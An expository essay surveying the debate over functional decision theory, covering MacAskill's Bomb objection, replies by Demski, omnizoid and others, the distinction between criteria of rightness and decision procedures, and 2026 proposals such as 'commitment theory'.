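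MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. He answers that an agent's own evidence has probability 1 for her, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

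Defenders of FDT start their sums before the prediction. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. The expected costs of the two policies are:

- Always take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D
- Always take Right: $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If the agent values her life at $10 million, the risk from Left costs her far less than a trillionth of a cent. People accept a much larger risk of death when they drive to a cheaper shop.

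Once she sees the bomb, the costs are different:

- Take Left: D
- Take Right: $100

The factor of 10⁻²⁴ was the chance that someone who takes Left would find a bomb there, and she has found one. Among 10²⁴ people with her policy, about one burns and the rest save $100 each, but she is the one who burns, and the others' savings don't benefit her. The first pair of sums would persuade her only if she already cared how her policy does in situations she knows she isn't in, and the sums give her no reason to start caring about that.

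A commenter under MacAskill's post said that she has probably been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose that beforehand she gave a one-in-a-billion chance to his real error rate being 1%. If she is the kind of person who takes Left, then after she finds a bomb, the 1% figure is about ten trillion times more likely than the advertised one. This has little effect on what FDT recommends, because FDT uses the probabilities she had before finding the bomb. Those put the average error rate at about 10⁻¹¹, so Left is still the better policy for anyone whose D is below $10 trillion. With D at $10 million, FDT recommends Right only if she expected an error rate above one in 100,000. Few real people would expect a lower error rate than that, so few real followers of FDT would take Left and burn.

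The structure of Bomb is older than FDT. It appears in Parfit's desert-island case against Gauthier and in Schwarz's $1 blackmail demand. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder verdict of the same kind, in which Fiona refuses a blackmailer who misjudged her. MacAskill removed the second person, whom a reader might want to defy, and stated the principle he thought FDT violates in such cases.

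### Demski's defense

Demski commented on a draft of the post and later published the comments under it. In Demski's view, Left isn't a bizarre choice, because it is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. When supporters say that UDT gets the most utility, they mean that it chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the agent's prior. Demski applied the same standard to FDT and agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares should have described a simple setting in which the claim is exact.

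Demski chose to work with a one-player game, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Game theorists often require a plan to be best from every point that play might reach, but UDT requires only that it be best from the start. In Bomb, taking Left is the best plan from the start, even though it is terrible from the branch where Left contains the bomb.

MacAskill thought this standard gave absurd results in everyday life. Suppose an agent's prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that avocado is the best choice by her prior, yet she should obviously have hummus. Demski replied that the prior is used to rank policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless" even by that prior. Demski's answer is right, and Dai's urn example had made the same point ten years earlier.

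Demski also argued that nobody should state a decision problem without "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario", which Demski called the problem's construction, and proposed scoring agents by how well they do under it. If MacAskill had said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, with no predictor, FDT would recommend Right. Followers of CDT and EDT see no difference between that problem and Bomb, but followers of FDT see them as entirely different problems. Demski compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

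Bomb meets Demski's demand for a construction, since MacAskill says how the agent came to face the boxes and how often the predictor errs. We can use that construction to calculate a score from the start of the story, but MacAskill denies that this score matters to someone who knows how the story turned out. The gambling comparison is also incomplete, because the gambler has already lost his money, while the agent hasn't yet burned and can still take Right.

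The agent in Bomb is more like a gambler who has lost and could walk away without paying. One defender of FDT used such a case against Guaranteed Payoffs. You bet with someone on a fair coin toss, and will either win $2 or lose $1. Once you have lost, you know for certain what each choice gets you, and the principle requires you to keep your dollar. Anyone who can predict this won't bet with you. By the same reasoning, Guaranteed Payoffs requires the hitchhiker not to pay the driver once she is in the city. So the principle isn't a neutral standard for judging FDT, because everyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay for the sake of her payoff has already rejected it. Still, many people would pay the driver and the winner of the bet because they owe them the money, and the agent in Bomb owes nobody anything.

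### What does the simulation see?

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left. Another commenter under his post pointed out that the answer changes what updateless theories recommend.

Suppose the simulated agent sees that Left is empty. It takes Left, as anyone would. So a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and her response to the bomb doesn't affect what he predicted. Her best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. That policy costs her $100 once in 10²⁴ cases and never kills her, so UDT recommends taking Right when she sees the bomb, as MacAskill does.

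If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter thought that a selfish agent should still take Right. If she is simulated, she stops existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left kills her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not for designing an AI, which doesn't need selfish values. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said that someone who never made that commitment can still rationally take Right.

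Omnizoid answered the suggestion that the agent in Bomb might be a simulation by stipulating that simulations aren't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is real. Readers objected that the predictor's simulation would also have to believe it was conscious, or it would reason differently from her and predict her badly. If it does believe this, she can't tell from her own belief whether she is the real agent or the simulation. This seems a good answer, but it helps FDT only if the predictor works by simulation, and he could use some other method.

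Two posts from July 2026 repair the case. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) points out that an accurate simulation must read the same note as the real agent. The predictor therefore has to write the note before he knows what the simulation will do, so its text can't reveal whether there is a bomb. In the post's repaired version, the predictor works out what the agent would do if she read the note, and leaves both the note and the bomb only if she would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rewrites the case as "Bomb*", in which the boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts, by a method the post doesn't specify, what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Taking Right now means being hit by a glitter bomb and spending several hours cleaning up. FDT recommends Left in both versions, so the gap in MacAskill's story was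 a flaw in the wording and doesn't save the theory from his objection.

*Pragmatic FDT* then defends Left by turning Bomb into a story about ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A policy of refusing keeps him away in all but one case in 10²⁴, and in that case refusing harms the company. The post treats this as a normal drawback of a good strategy, and sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". The comparison makes Left easier to understand, but partly by giving the predictor a motive. Refusing to pay an extortionist seems sensible because it discourages him, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and has no stake in the outcome.

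### Scots, genes and sharp jumps

MacAskill's next objection concerns predictors who don't run anything like the agent's decision function. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. Or he might know how the agent chose last time, or have painted a box her favorite color. A forecast only slightly better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem. But such a forecast doesn't seem to depend on the output of her decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most feasible predictors would work this way. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated theories like FDT in the first place.

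Demski suggested accepting that result. Yudkowsky and Soares already endorse one-boxing in transparent Newcomb, even though the agent's choice is no evidence about what the box contains, so there may also be cases where her choice is evidence but she should take both boxes. Soares and Levinstein describe such a case, in which the predictor looks at eye color. MacAskill replied that this removes much of FDT's motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction. Demski admitted to feeling that FDT takes both boxes more often than one would like, and treated avoiding this as a requirement for a future account of logical counterfactuals.

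MacAskill's example is weaker than his general point. An Englishwoman who knows her own nationality, like the blue-eyed agent, takes both boxes under EDT too, so a one-boxer has no reason to object. The objection works only if the agent can't observe the trait in herself, as with a gene. Then EDT recommends one box and FDT recommends both, and someone who finds one-boxing obvious, however the predictor works, has a reason to prefer EDT.

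MacAskill also argued that FDT's advice would change implausibly suddenly. In one case, a physical condition makes people take one box and also, by some mindless process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, the process includes a person who examines the agent for the condition and adds the money if he finds it. He is making a prediction, so presumably FDT recommends taking one box. Many other cases lie between these two, in which the person barely understands what he is doing or the mindless process is a little more like a mind. At some point, a tiny physical change has to switch FDT's recommendation.

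Demski answered that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight change can reverse their ranking. A small change in the probability that one thing causes another can also switch CDT's advice.

This is a good reply if the prediction's dependence on the agent's function can be uncertain or partial. Let d be her probability that an otherwise perfect predictor's forecast follows her function's output. Taking one box gains her d × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she should switch from two boxes to one when d passes 0.001. Her two options are worth the same at that point, so the value of her best option doesn't jump. But if dependence is all or nothing and she knows every physical detail, d must jump from 0 to 1 somewhere, and MacAskill can ask why it should jump there.

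*Pragmatic FDT* offers a procedure for estimating something like d. Its author, who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, wrote it in reply to omnizoid's essay. The agent decides in four steps:

1. Work out the best act under CDT and its expected utility.
2. Search for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match her own way of deciding, once their inputs and outputs are relabeled.
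3. For each match, find the best way to decide if the other process decides correspondingly, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.
4. Adopt the best of these if it beats the act from step 1. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

She looks for matches using tools that programmers and scientists already use. She can check whether two machines run the same code, search for inputs on which two programs differ, or test a supposed predictor in randomized trials to find out whether he is merely relying on a gene.

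The post accepts more sudden changes in the agent's choice than MacAskill had alleged. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, because she finds no match. She usually takes both with a shrewd human judge of character too, because his gut feeling follows her reasoning too loosely. She takes one box with a real simulator, unless she is clever enough to tell when she is inside a simulation, in which case she takes one box there and both outside. The post defends these changes as correct, since they occur wherever the agent gains or loses a chance to benefit from a match.

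### Two calculators

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two machines run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which algorithm the foreign one runs. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation of her, so FDT could recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

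Philosophers of mind have tried to say when two physical systems perform the same computation. MacAskill worries that most of their accounts allow one system to perform a great many computations at once. Some process in the US economy might then happen to match the agent's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

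Demski called this a big challenge and agreed that a successful theory must not bring in the economy, but gave two reasons for hope. First, Bayesians already accept that the right probabilities for a problem are partly up to the agent, and facts about what depends on her algorithm might be subjective in the same way. Second, anyone who thinks that suffering consists in certain computations already needs facts about which computations a brain performs. A commenter on omnizoid's essay pointed to work by the philosopher David Chalmers, under which the two calculators would count as one algorithm with different labels.

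In *Pragmatic FDT*, too, the calculators match once someone relabels the outputs, whatever their makers intended. A match counts only if the agent can find it, test it and gain from it, and nobody has proposed such a match between a brain and the US economy. Relabeling alone would allow far too many matches, because any single yes-or-no event matches any single yes-or-no choice under one labeling or the other. Whether two things match therefore has to depend mainly on testing them over many different inputs.

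This is the most complete reply to MacAskill's objection so far, but it changes the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT bases what the agent should do on which things really depend on her decision function. The pragmatic version bases it on which matches she can find, and the post accepts that two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding them. An engineer can accept that result too, but MacAskill was asking what makes a choice rational, and he would probably regard the pragmatic version as describing a useful method rather than answering his question.

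### The essay of June 2026

Defenses of FDT appeared on LessWrong in 2021, 2022 and 2025. Omnizoid, who writes the blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, reopened the argument on 29 June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, claiming that FDT gives almost no recommendations and that the few it seems to give are wrong.

Omnizoid supports the second claim mostly with borrowed or reused cases. The essay quotes Bomb in full and adds a story in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. This story is a variant of omnizoid's earlier leg-cutting case. The essay's distinction between a rational act and an advantageous disposition goes back to Gibbard and Harper, and omnizoid had already relied on it in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*.

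omnizoid goes further than MacAskill by arguing that FDT gives no recommendation at all. A realistic predictor won't run exactly the agent's algorithm, so FDT's recommendation depends on whether his algorithm's output would be different if hers were, and omnizoid sees no fact that could settle this. One repair is to use what the agent would expect his algorithm to do if she learned her own output instead, but this relies on correlation and makes FDT an updateless form of EDT, which recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

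Suppose FDT is repaired so that the agent counts only correlations with other algorithms, and a lesion no longer matters. Omnizoid imagines an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's choice is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so under the repaired theory she should again abstain. FDT therefore needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are connected that goes beyond the correlation between their outputs, and omnizoid doubts that one exists. Neither MacAskill nor Schwarz had followed the possible repairs this far.

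Readers replied that mathematicians can prove, without comparing any outputs, that two different sorting methods always give the same result. One reader imagined an agent whose twin is written in a programming language that differs from her own only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, and therefore that her twin will cooperate if she does. This example refutes the essay's claim that FDT yields no answer in *any* situation, and omnizoid elsewhere makes an exception for exact simulations. The example doesn't help with a human predictor, or with two programs that agree only most of the time, which are the cases people might face.

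Omnizoid imagined a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing, and two predictors. The first looks for the gene. The second runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate and errs exactly when the gene and the person's choice don't match, so the two predictors always make the same prediction. Omnizoid said that FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second. That would violate the essay's principle of "Equivalent predictions", that if two methods always give the same prediction, it can't matter which one the predictor used.

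Several readers pointed out that FDT recommends both boxes in each case. If the simulation errs whenever the gene and the choice disagree, it always predicts the choice the gene indicates. A carrier who takes one box makes that prediction wrong without changing it. Omnizoid could have answered that the two methods make the same predictions in fact but would make different ones if the agent's function returned something else. On that account, FDT would treat the methods differently, but they would no longer be equivalent in the respect relevant to FDT, and the principle would be much less obvious.

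By 30 June the version on omnizoid's blog no longer contained the argument, though its summary still listed the conclusion that FDT distinguishes between perfectly correlated predictors. The copy on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, still contained the whole argument on 22 August. Neither version mentions a retraction, although both mark a correction about how many academics accept FDT. Omnizoid seems to have removed the argument from the blog but overlooked the summary and the EA Forum copy.

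The essay was unpopular on LessWrong, where FDT is popular. The list of links under MacAskill's post shows its score from reader votes as −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the EA Forum. The two July replies have scores of 36 and 61 on LessWrong. Some of the hostility may have been a reaction to the essay's tone, which one EA Forum reader called insulting. Another reader there found the essay funny but wrong.

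The more popular reply, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, concedes omnizoid's main point about rationality. It proposes that LessWrong writers call their subject commitment theory instead of decision theory. It asks readers to make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who has made it takes Left in Bomb* out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that the act is irrational. The post says this gives the same recommendations as FDT. Its author still considers the usual LessWrong view closer to the truth.

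That position is close to what causal decision theorists have said since the 1980s about making oneself a one-boxer. In both cases, a commitment can only influence predictions made after it. If the predictor in Bomb* died before the agent committed, committing to Left gained her nothing by causal standards. The post answers that this doesn't matter because nobody has studied real people closely enough before they committed. That may be true, but Bomb* stipulates a predictor who did study the agent that closely.

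The post also discusses Gauthier, McClennen, Fisher, Spohn and Meacham, as Schwarz had asked Yudkowsky and Soares to do. It calls Meacham's cohesive decision theory FDT's closest academic relative and praises the footnote in which he anticipated updatelessness. Its author admits to not having read any of the papers in full.

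## What each side means by a decision theory

Some of the dispute over Bomb arises because people expect different things from a decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill explained the difference with chess. Whoever checkmates first wins, but that standard is little help in choosing a move, so players rely on rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are rational, much as checkmate determines who wins. A decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to decide, like the players' rules. Someone could satisfy the utilitarian criterion in every decision without having heard of utilitarianism, and someone who tries to apply it directly may do worse by that criterion.

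### Which of the two is FDT?

MacAskill couldn't tell which of these Yudkowsky and Soares were offering. He found that when they claim FDT gets more utility, they measure it in several ways. Most often they compare what followers of each theory get over their lives, but they sometimes compare the average over many repetitions of one problem, or the results in worlds the agent knows she isn't in. On the lifetime reading, FDT is the best procedure to have, and an act is right if it conforms to the best procedure. CDT and EDT assess acts directly, so MacAskill thought it odd to present the three as rivals.

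MacAskill also doubted that FDT is the best decision procedure, because which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked which theory a parent would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answered that if he didn't know what was in Newcomb's boxes, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he had seen inside them and she hadn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took the extra $1,000. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. She also couldn't use one of these theories for every decision, because considering every possible act and state of the world would take years, so rules of thumb would serve her better. The daughter example is a poor test of CDT, though, because people hope for whatever would be good news, and CDT doesn't rank acts that way. A causal decision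 theorist would also be glad to learn that she was about to take one box, but she would still take both.

The same distinction came up in November 2019, when Buck Shlegeris of MIRI took public questions in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. A reader was troubled that the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves couldn't tell whether the new theories were real competitors or only intriguing ideas. Shlegeris guessed that philosophers cared less than he did about which theory would have good results in an agent he built. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford with some sympathy for CDT, thought that most philosophers were instead asking what makes a decision rational.

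Garfinkel distinguishes a claim about rationality, R_CDT, from a decision procedure, P_CDT. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it has the best expected effects. P_CDT is the procedure of always doing what is rational according to R_CDT. Someone can accept R_CDT without wanting to build an AI that runs P_CDT, because under R_CDT, an engineer should build whichever AI has the best expected effects, and that may be one that runs a different procedure. For example, an AI that ran P_CDT would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and usually find the opaque one empty. Garfinkel didn't think anyone should build such an AI, and he didn't think the few other people he knew who favored CDT wanted to build one either.

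Philosophers had this distinction long before 2019, and not all of them use it to defend CDT. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that start from the difference between evaluating acts and evaluating deliberative procedures, and end by defending the rationality of acting on a beneficial procedure even against one's present preferences. Gauthier had reasoned in much the same way from the rationality of dispositions to the rationality of acts. Drawing the distinction therefore doesn't settle whether a good procedure makes the acts it produces rational.

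### Global CDT and Son of CDT

MacAskill liked one aspect of LessWrong's discussions, their attention to what sort of agent to be. He proposed to keep it by applying CDT to everything that can be evaluated, including acts, characters and rules. Under this "global" CDT, the right act, character or rule is the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but the right sort of person to be may still be a cooperator if other people can judge her character or if cooperating now brings more chances to cooperate later. MacAskill denied that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the act and the character are different things.

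Demski replied that the global view can also evaluate the output of an algorithm on a given input. If the predictor in Bomb runs the agent's algorithm, then the output "Left" has better expected effects than the output "Right". Under global CDT, "Left" would then be the best output, but Right would be the best act. Demski thought a theory should make these levels agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy consists of the best acts. A CDT agent who can choose how she will decide in future will often prefer FDT to her own theory, whereas an FDT agent will keep hers. MacAskill sees no reason why the levels have to agree, so this argument will persuade only people who already want them to.

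LessWrong writers call the theory that a CDT agent would actually switch to "Son of CDT", and it differs from FDT. Suppose that on Monday a follower of CDT rewrites her own way of deciding, and that she will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. If the predictor is going to examine her on Tuesday, making herself into a one-boxer causes the opaque box to be full. If he worked out her choice on Sunday, nothing she does on Monday can affect the box, so she leaves herself a two-boxer for that case. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

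| | Predicted on Tuesday | Predicted on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Son of CDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Soares and Fallenstein gave a harsher example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A blackmailer obtains an AI's original source code before the AI has a chance to modify itself. An AI that follows CDT concludes that modifying itself to refuse would gain it nothing, because the blackmailer can already use the original code to predict whether it will pay. It pays, and so would any successor it chose.

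Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who joined the 2019 discussion, thought it was arbitrary for dates to matter in Son of CDT. He imagined voters who would do better by coordinating, one of whom had switched to Son of CDT when she turned 20. She would coordinate with friends because of the summer they spent discussing voting after her birthday, but would ignore the summer before it. Garfinkel answered that she would ignore both, because changing only herself to take account of such correlations wouldn't cause a better result. Each seems right about some cases. She has a causal reason to become a cooperator if her change of mind influences her friends, but not if she and her friends merely read the same book, even after her birthday. She cares about which later events she can affect by rewriting herself, and that isn't arbitrary from the causal point of view.

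### Is it a dispute about words?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most conciliatory account in a 2019 podcast interview. He separated the choice between causal and evidential reasoning, on which he thought both groups were divided, from the question of updatelessness. He called much of the dispute over updatelessness semantic. In his account, people who build AI want to know how a machine should decide, and he hoped that nobody would want it to use causal decision theory. Philosophers, he thought, use the word "right" for something else. He said most causal decision theorists would agree that, if they could, they should stop doing what is right and become the kind of person it is advantageous to be.

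Christiano described the difference as partly a disagreement about facts, not only about words. At the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker, he would take seriously the possibility that he exists only in the driver's imagination. A causal decision theorist could still accept his practical advice. Before revealing a secret, for example, he would take into account the effects of others having expected him to reveal it, including that they might never have told him.

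Bensinger rejected the idea that the two groups had different subjects. He said that asking what makes a decision good in an AI is the same as asking what makes it good in a brain, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators even though they use different algorithms. He also denied that philosophers study criteria while MIRI studies procedures. MIRI's researchers were mainly interested in the criterion, which is partly why they called their theory "functional" and not "algorithmic", and philosophers had proposed step-by-step procedures, as Joyce and Arntzenius did for Death in Damascus. He said MIRI studied decision theory because the failures of CDT and EDT suggested that people misunderstood something basic about decisions, not because it wanted to pick a theory to install in an AI.

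The 2017 paper supports Bensinger about its aim, since Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a "theory of rational choice". MacAskill's confusion is still understandable, because their argument about the daughter concerns which procedure it would be good for her to have. Garfinkel set out what it would take to get from that argument to a conclusion about the criterion:

1. Agents who use CDT as their procedure get less utility than agents who use some other procedure.
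2. Agents should use the procedure that gets them the most utility.
3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, it is not the correct criterion.
5. So CDT is not the correct criterion.

Garfinkel doubted step 4. A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should not use it. Many philosophers think utilitarianism is self-effacing but do not conclude that it is false. Garfinkel gave more weight to a different principle, similar to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, that it is never rational to make a choice that will definitely make things worse. CDT satisfies this principle but is self-effacing, while UDT avoids being self-effacing but violates the principle in Bomb. Garfinkel could offer only his intuition about which failing was worse.

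Bensinger thought he could do without step 4. Once a causal decision theorist becomes Son of CDT, she too will sometimes leave $1,000 behind, so she has given up CDT's attraction and still gets less than a follower of FDT. Garfinkel answered that whether she "gets less" depends on the measure. If procedures are judged by what adopting them would cause, Son of CDT is the best by definition. Bensinger wanted to compare actual average winnings instead, because the theories disagree about what expected utility is. Averaging removes the effects of luck, but one still has to choose which agents to include. Schwarz's test, which compares only agents who already face a given problem, favors CDT in the case of the blackmailer who misjudges a few refusers.

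Bensinger also asked what would make a principle like Garfinkel's correct. Two alien species that disagreed about how many protons a carbon atom has could settle the question by examining one, but he saw nothing similar that would show CDT to be the most rational theory. Another commenter suggested that there might be no perfect criterion, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, and added that AI researchers would then have even less reason to read academic decision theory, since its main question would have no answer.

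### Three axes and three names

Bensinger published the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* in August 2021. It began when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, asked for a case where FDT and an updateless version of EDT disagree. The answers showed that MIRI's researchers used "FDT" in different ways. Garrabrant's three questions help to sort out these uses: whether an agent identifies with an algorithm or a physical object, whether she compares options by conditionals, as in EDT, or by counterfactuals, as in CDT, and whether she updates. An agent who identifies with a physical object controls one body, while one who identifies with an algorithm controls whatever that algorithm controls, including a twin's choice.

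Demski wanted to divide the first axis further. An agent who controls all her copies may still think only about what they should do now, not about her whole policy. She can handle Newcomb's problem but may find transparent Newcomb baffling, because the predictor there responds to what she *would* do on seeing a full box. Demski thought many LessWrong readers had once been in this position. An agent can also choose a policy without being updateless, as in TDT, which let her consider her policy but had her update first.

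Carlsmith had been treating FDT as updateless CDT. Demski said FDT was a framework for MIRI-style theories, some of which update, and that an updateful FDT is basically TDT. Bensinger excluded TDT from FDT. He said FDT was meant to commit to the algorithm view and to updatelessness but leave the other question open.

| | Agent identifies with | Compares options by | Updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Physical object | Counterfactuals | Yes |
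| EDT | Physical object | Conditionals | Yes |
| TDT | Algorithm | Counterfactuals | Yes |
| UDT, as Dai prefers it | Algorithm | Conditionals | No |
| FDT, by the 2017 formula | Algorithm | Counterfactuals | No |
| FDT, according to Bensinger | Algorithm | Either | No |
| FDT, according to Demski | Algorithm | Either | Either |

The formula in the 2017 paper supports Bensinger's claim about updating, because the agent doesn't condition on what she observes. On the second axis, the formula seems to fit Carlsmith's reading, because it sets a variable in a causal graph. Bensinger admitted that the paper hadn't made clear that it also allowed conditionals. Garrabrant even leaned toward conditionals for an ideal reasoner, but thought that a real agent who pretended to be ideal could cause a catastrophe.

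Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "a decision theory" and not a family of them because they wrote their paper for philosophers, who count CDT as one theory although they have stated it in many ways. Bensinger guessed that a philosopher might sort ten algorithms into two theories where MIRI's circle would sort them into about eight. FDT can therefore be a single theory in the philosophers' sense and still have versions that disagree.

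Bensinger gave several reasons why the paper didn't use Dai's name for the theory. "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on, and people already used it for many different things. "UDT 1.1", the name for the version that chooses a whole policy, was clearer but clumsy. Some people also took UDT to include a view about anthropics, the study of how to reason about which observer one is, and a separate name let people assess the rest separately. Soares added that Dai didn't endorse the paper's emphasis on causal graphs, which Soares remembered as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

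Dai had second thoughts about the name in July 2026. Commenting on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), an essay by the LessWrong writer Elias Schmied, he said he knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT. He thought FDT's greater prominence was "more sociopolitical than based on the merits" and came mainly from the academic paper and Yudkowsky's preference for counterfactuals. He hadn't objected when he reviewed the draft because he expected rapid progress to make the choice of version unimportant. Progress had since stalled, and outsiders were judging the whole LessWrong community by FDT. His complaint about the name is fair, because an academic reader who rejects FDT's causal graphs could easily miss that UDT's inventor has doubts about them too.

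### "Commitment theory"

Earlier that month, Schmied had proposed the name "commitment theory" and the "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In terms of Garrabrant's axes, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* assigns the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals to decision theory, and updatelessness to commitment theory.

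The proposal resembles global CDT, but Schmied argued that global CDT fails in a counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. If the coin landed tails, heads was never possible, so once the agent knows the result, a disposition to pay only loses her money. That is true if she first considers the matter after the toss. Before the toss, she doesn't know how the coin will land, so the disposition is worth having even if physics has already fixed the result. The great commitment is a disposition, so global CDT can recommend it to anyone no predictor has studied yet. The two proposals differ over someone who hears "tails" before she has committed to anything.

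In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Dai objected that the reframing gives up the fight over the word "rational". He cared more about that fight than about making LessWrong's recommendations palatable, partly because he had little idea what those recommendations were. He hoped for an account of rationality under which people should always do what is rational, and saw no reason to give up on one before someone had ruled it out. Schmied replied that he meant the new framing as a way to start a conversation with someone who disagrees, though he had not yet tried it in one when Dai asked.

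Yudkowsky objected that a follower of CDT who makes a grand commitment ends up following Son of CDT, which isn't the same as FDT. Schmied repeated that nobody has studied people closely enough for the difference to matter. Other readers doubted that they could commit so firmly. One said they would pay a few hundred dollars out of loyalty to a past self but would not burn to death out of the same loyalty.

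The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed his own way to reconcile CDT and FDT. He suggested that CDT is right about which act is rational, that FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational, and that Newcomb's problem shows the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied and Yudkowsky both rejected this. Schmied pointed out that FDT's defenders say the *act* is correct. Yudkowsky said that FDT takes the agent's algorithm as fixed and compares the outputs it might have, rather than comparing algorithms. Demski had made the same point in 2021, saying that an agent can't change her whole algorithm but does control her policy. In answer to MacAskill's original question, then, FDT's supporters mean it as a criterion, although one that evaluates something other than a physical act.

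### The verdicts that still differ

If the dispute over updatelessness were only about words, it should disappear when people stop using the word "rational" and say what they would do. One test case is the blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and targets only those he expects to pay. Most of the answers in the table are inferred from the two theories, not taken from a published list.

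| | Causal decision theorist | Updateless decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has studied you yet. What should you become? | Someone who refuses | Someone who refuses |
| You never thought about it, and the threat has arrived. What do you do? | Pay | Refuse |
| He will study your AI when it is finished. What do you build? | An AI that refuses | An AI that refuses |
| He has already predicted what you will build and acted on it. What do you build? | An AI that pays | An AI that refuses |

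Christiano's diagnosis fits the first and third rows. In the second, the two people do different things with their money, whatever terms they use. Schmied considered the second row's kind of case the only one in which FDT departs from ordinary decision theory. His example was an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is switched on, before it can commit to anything. He could call this the only kind because he counted EDT as ordinary, and EDT already recommends cooperating with a twin.

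The fourth row is a problem for the claim that everyone agrees about which AI to build. Let q be the probability that the blackmailer has already set his threat in motion. A causal engineer treats q as fixed, so she expects to lose q × $1,000 if her AI pays and q × $1,000,000 if it refuses, and she builds one that pays. An updateless engineer thinks that q depends on what she decides to build, so she builds one that refuses, as long as the blackmailer seldom threatens refusers by mistake. They would disagree in the same way if they were the blackmail victims themselves. Garfinkel had begun to suspect something like this by the end of the 2019 discussion. He still thought all the theories favored building AIs that one-box and twins that cooperate, but he was less sure that they agreed about every case of cooperation without causal influence.

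Schmied thought the remaining disagreement was about metaphysics. He argued that someone who refuses to pay after the threat has arrived must believe that other branches of reality exist, that refusing can make her present situation never have happened, or that she might be an abstract computation and not a person receiving a threat. He found such beliefs plausible, and he says in his summary of the series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, that he goes on to argue that the metaphysics is true. He wanted FDT's defenders to state these beliefs openly. Dai replied that he had done so himself in 2009, when he suggested that a general decision theory should allow for the existence of every mathematical structure.

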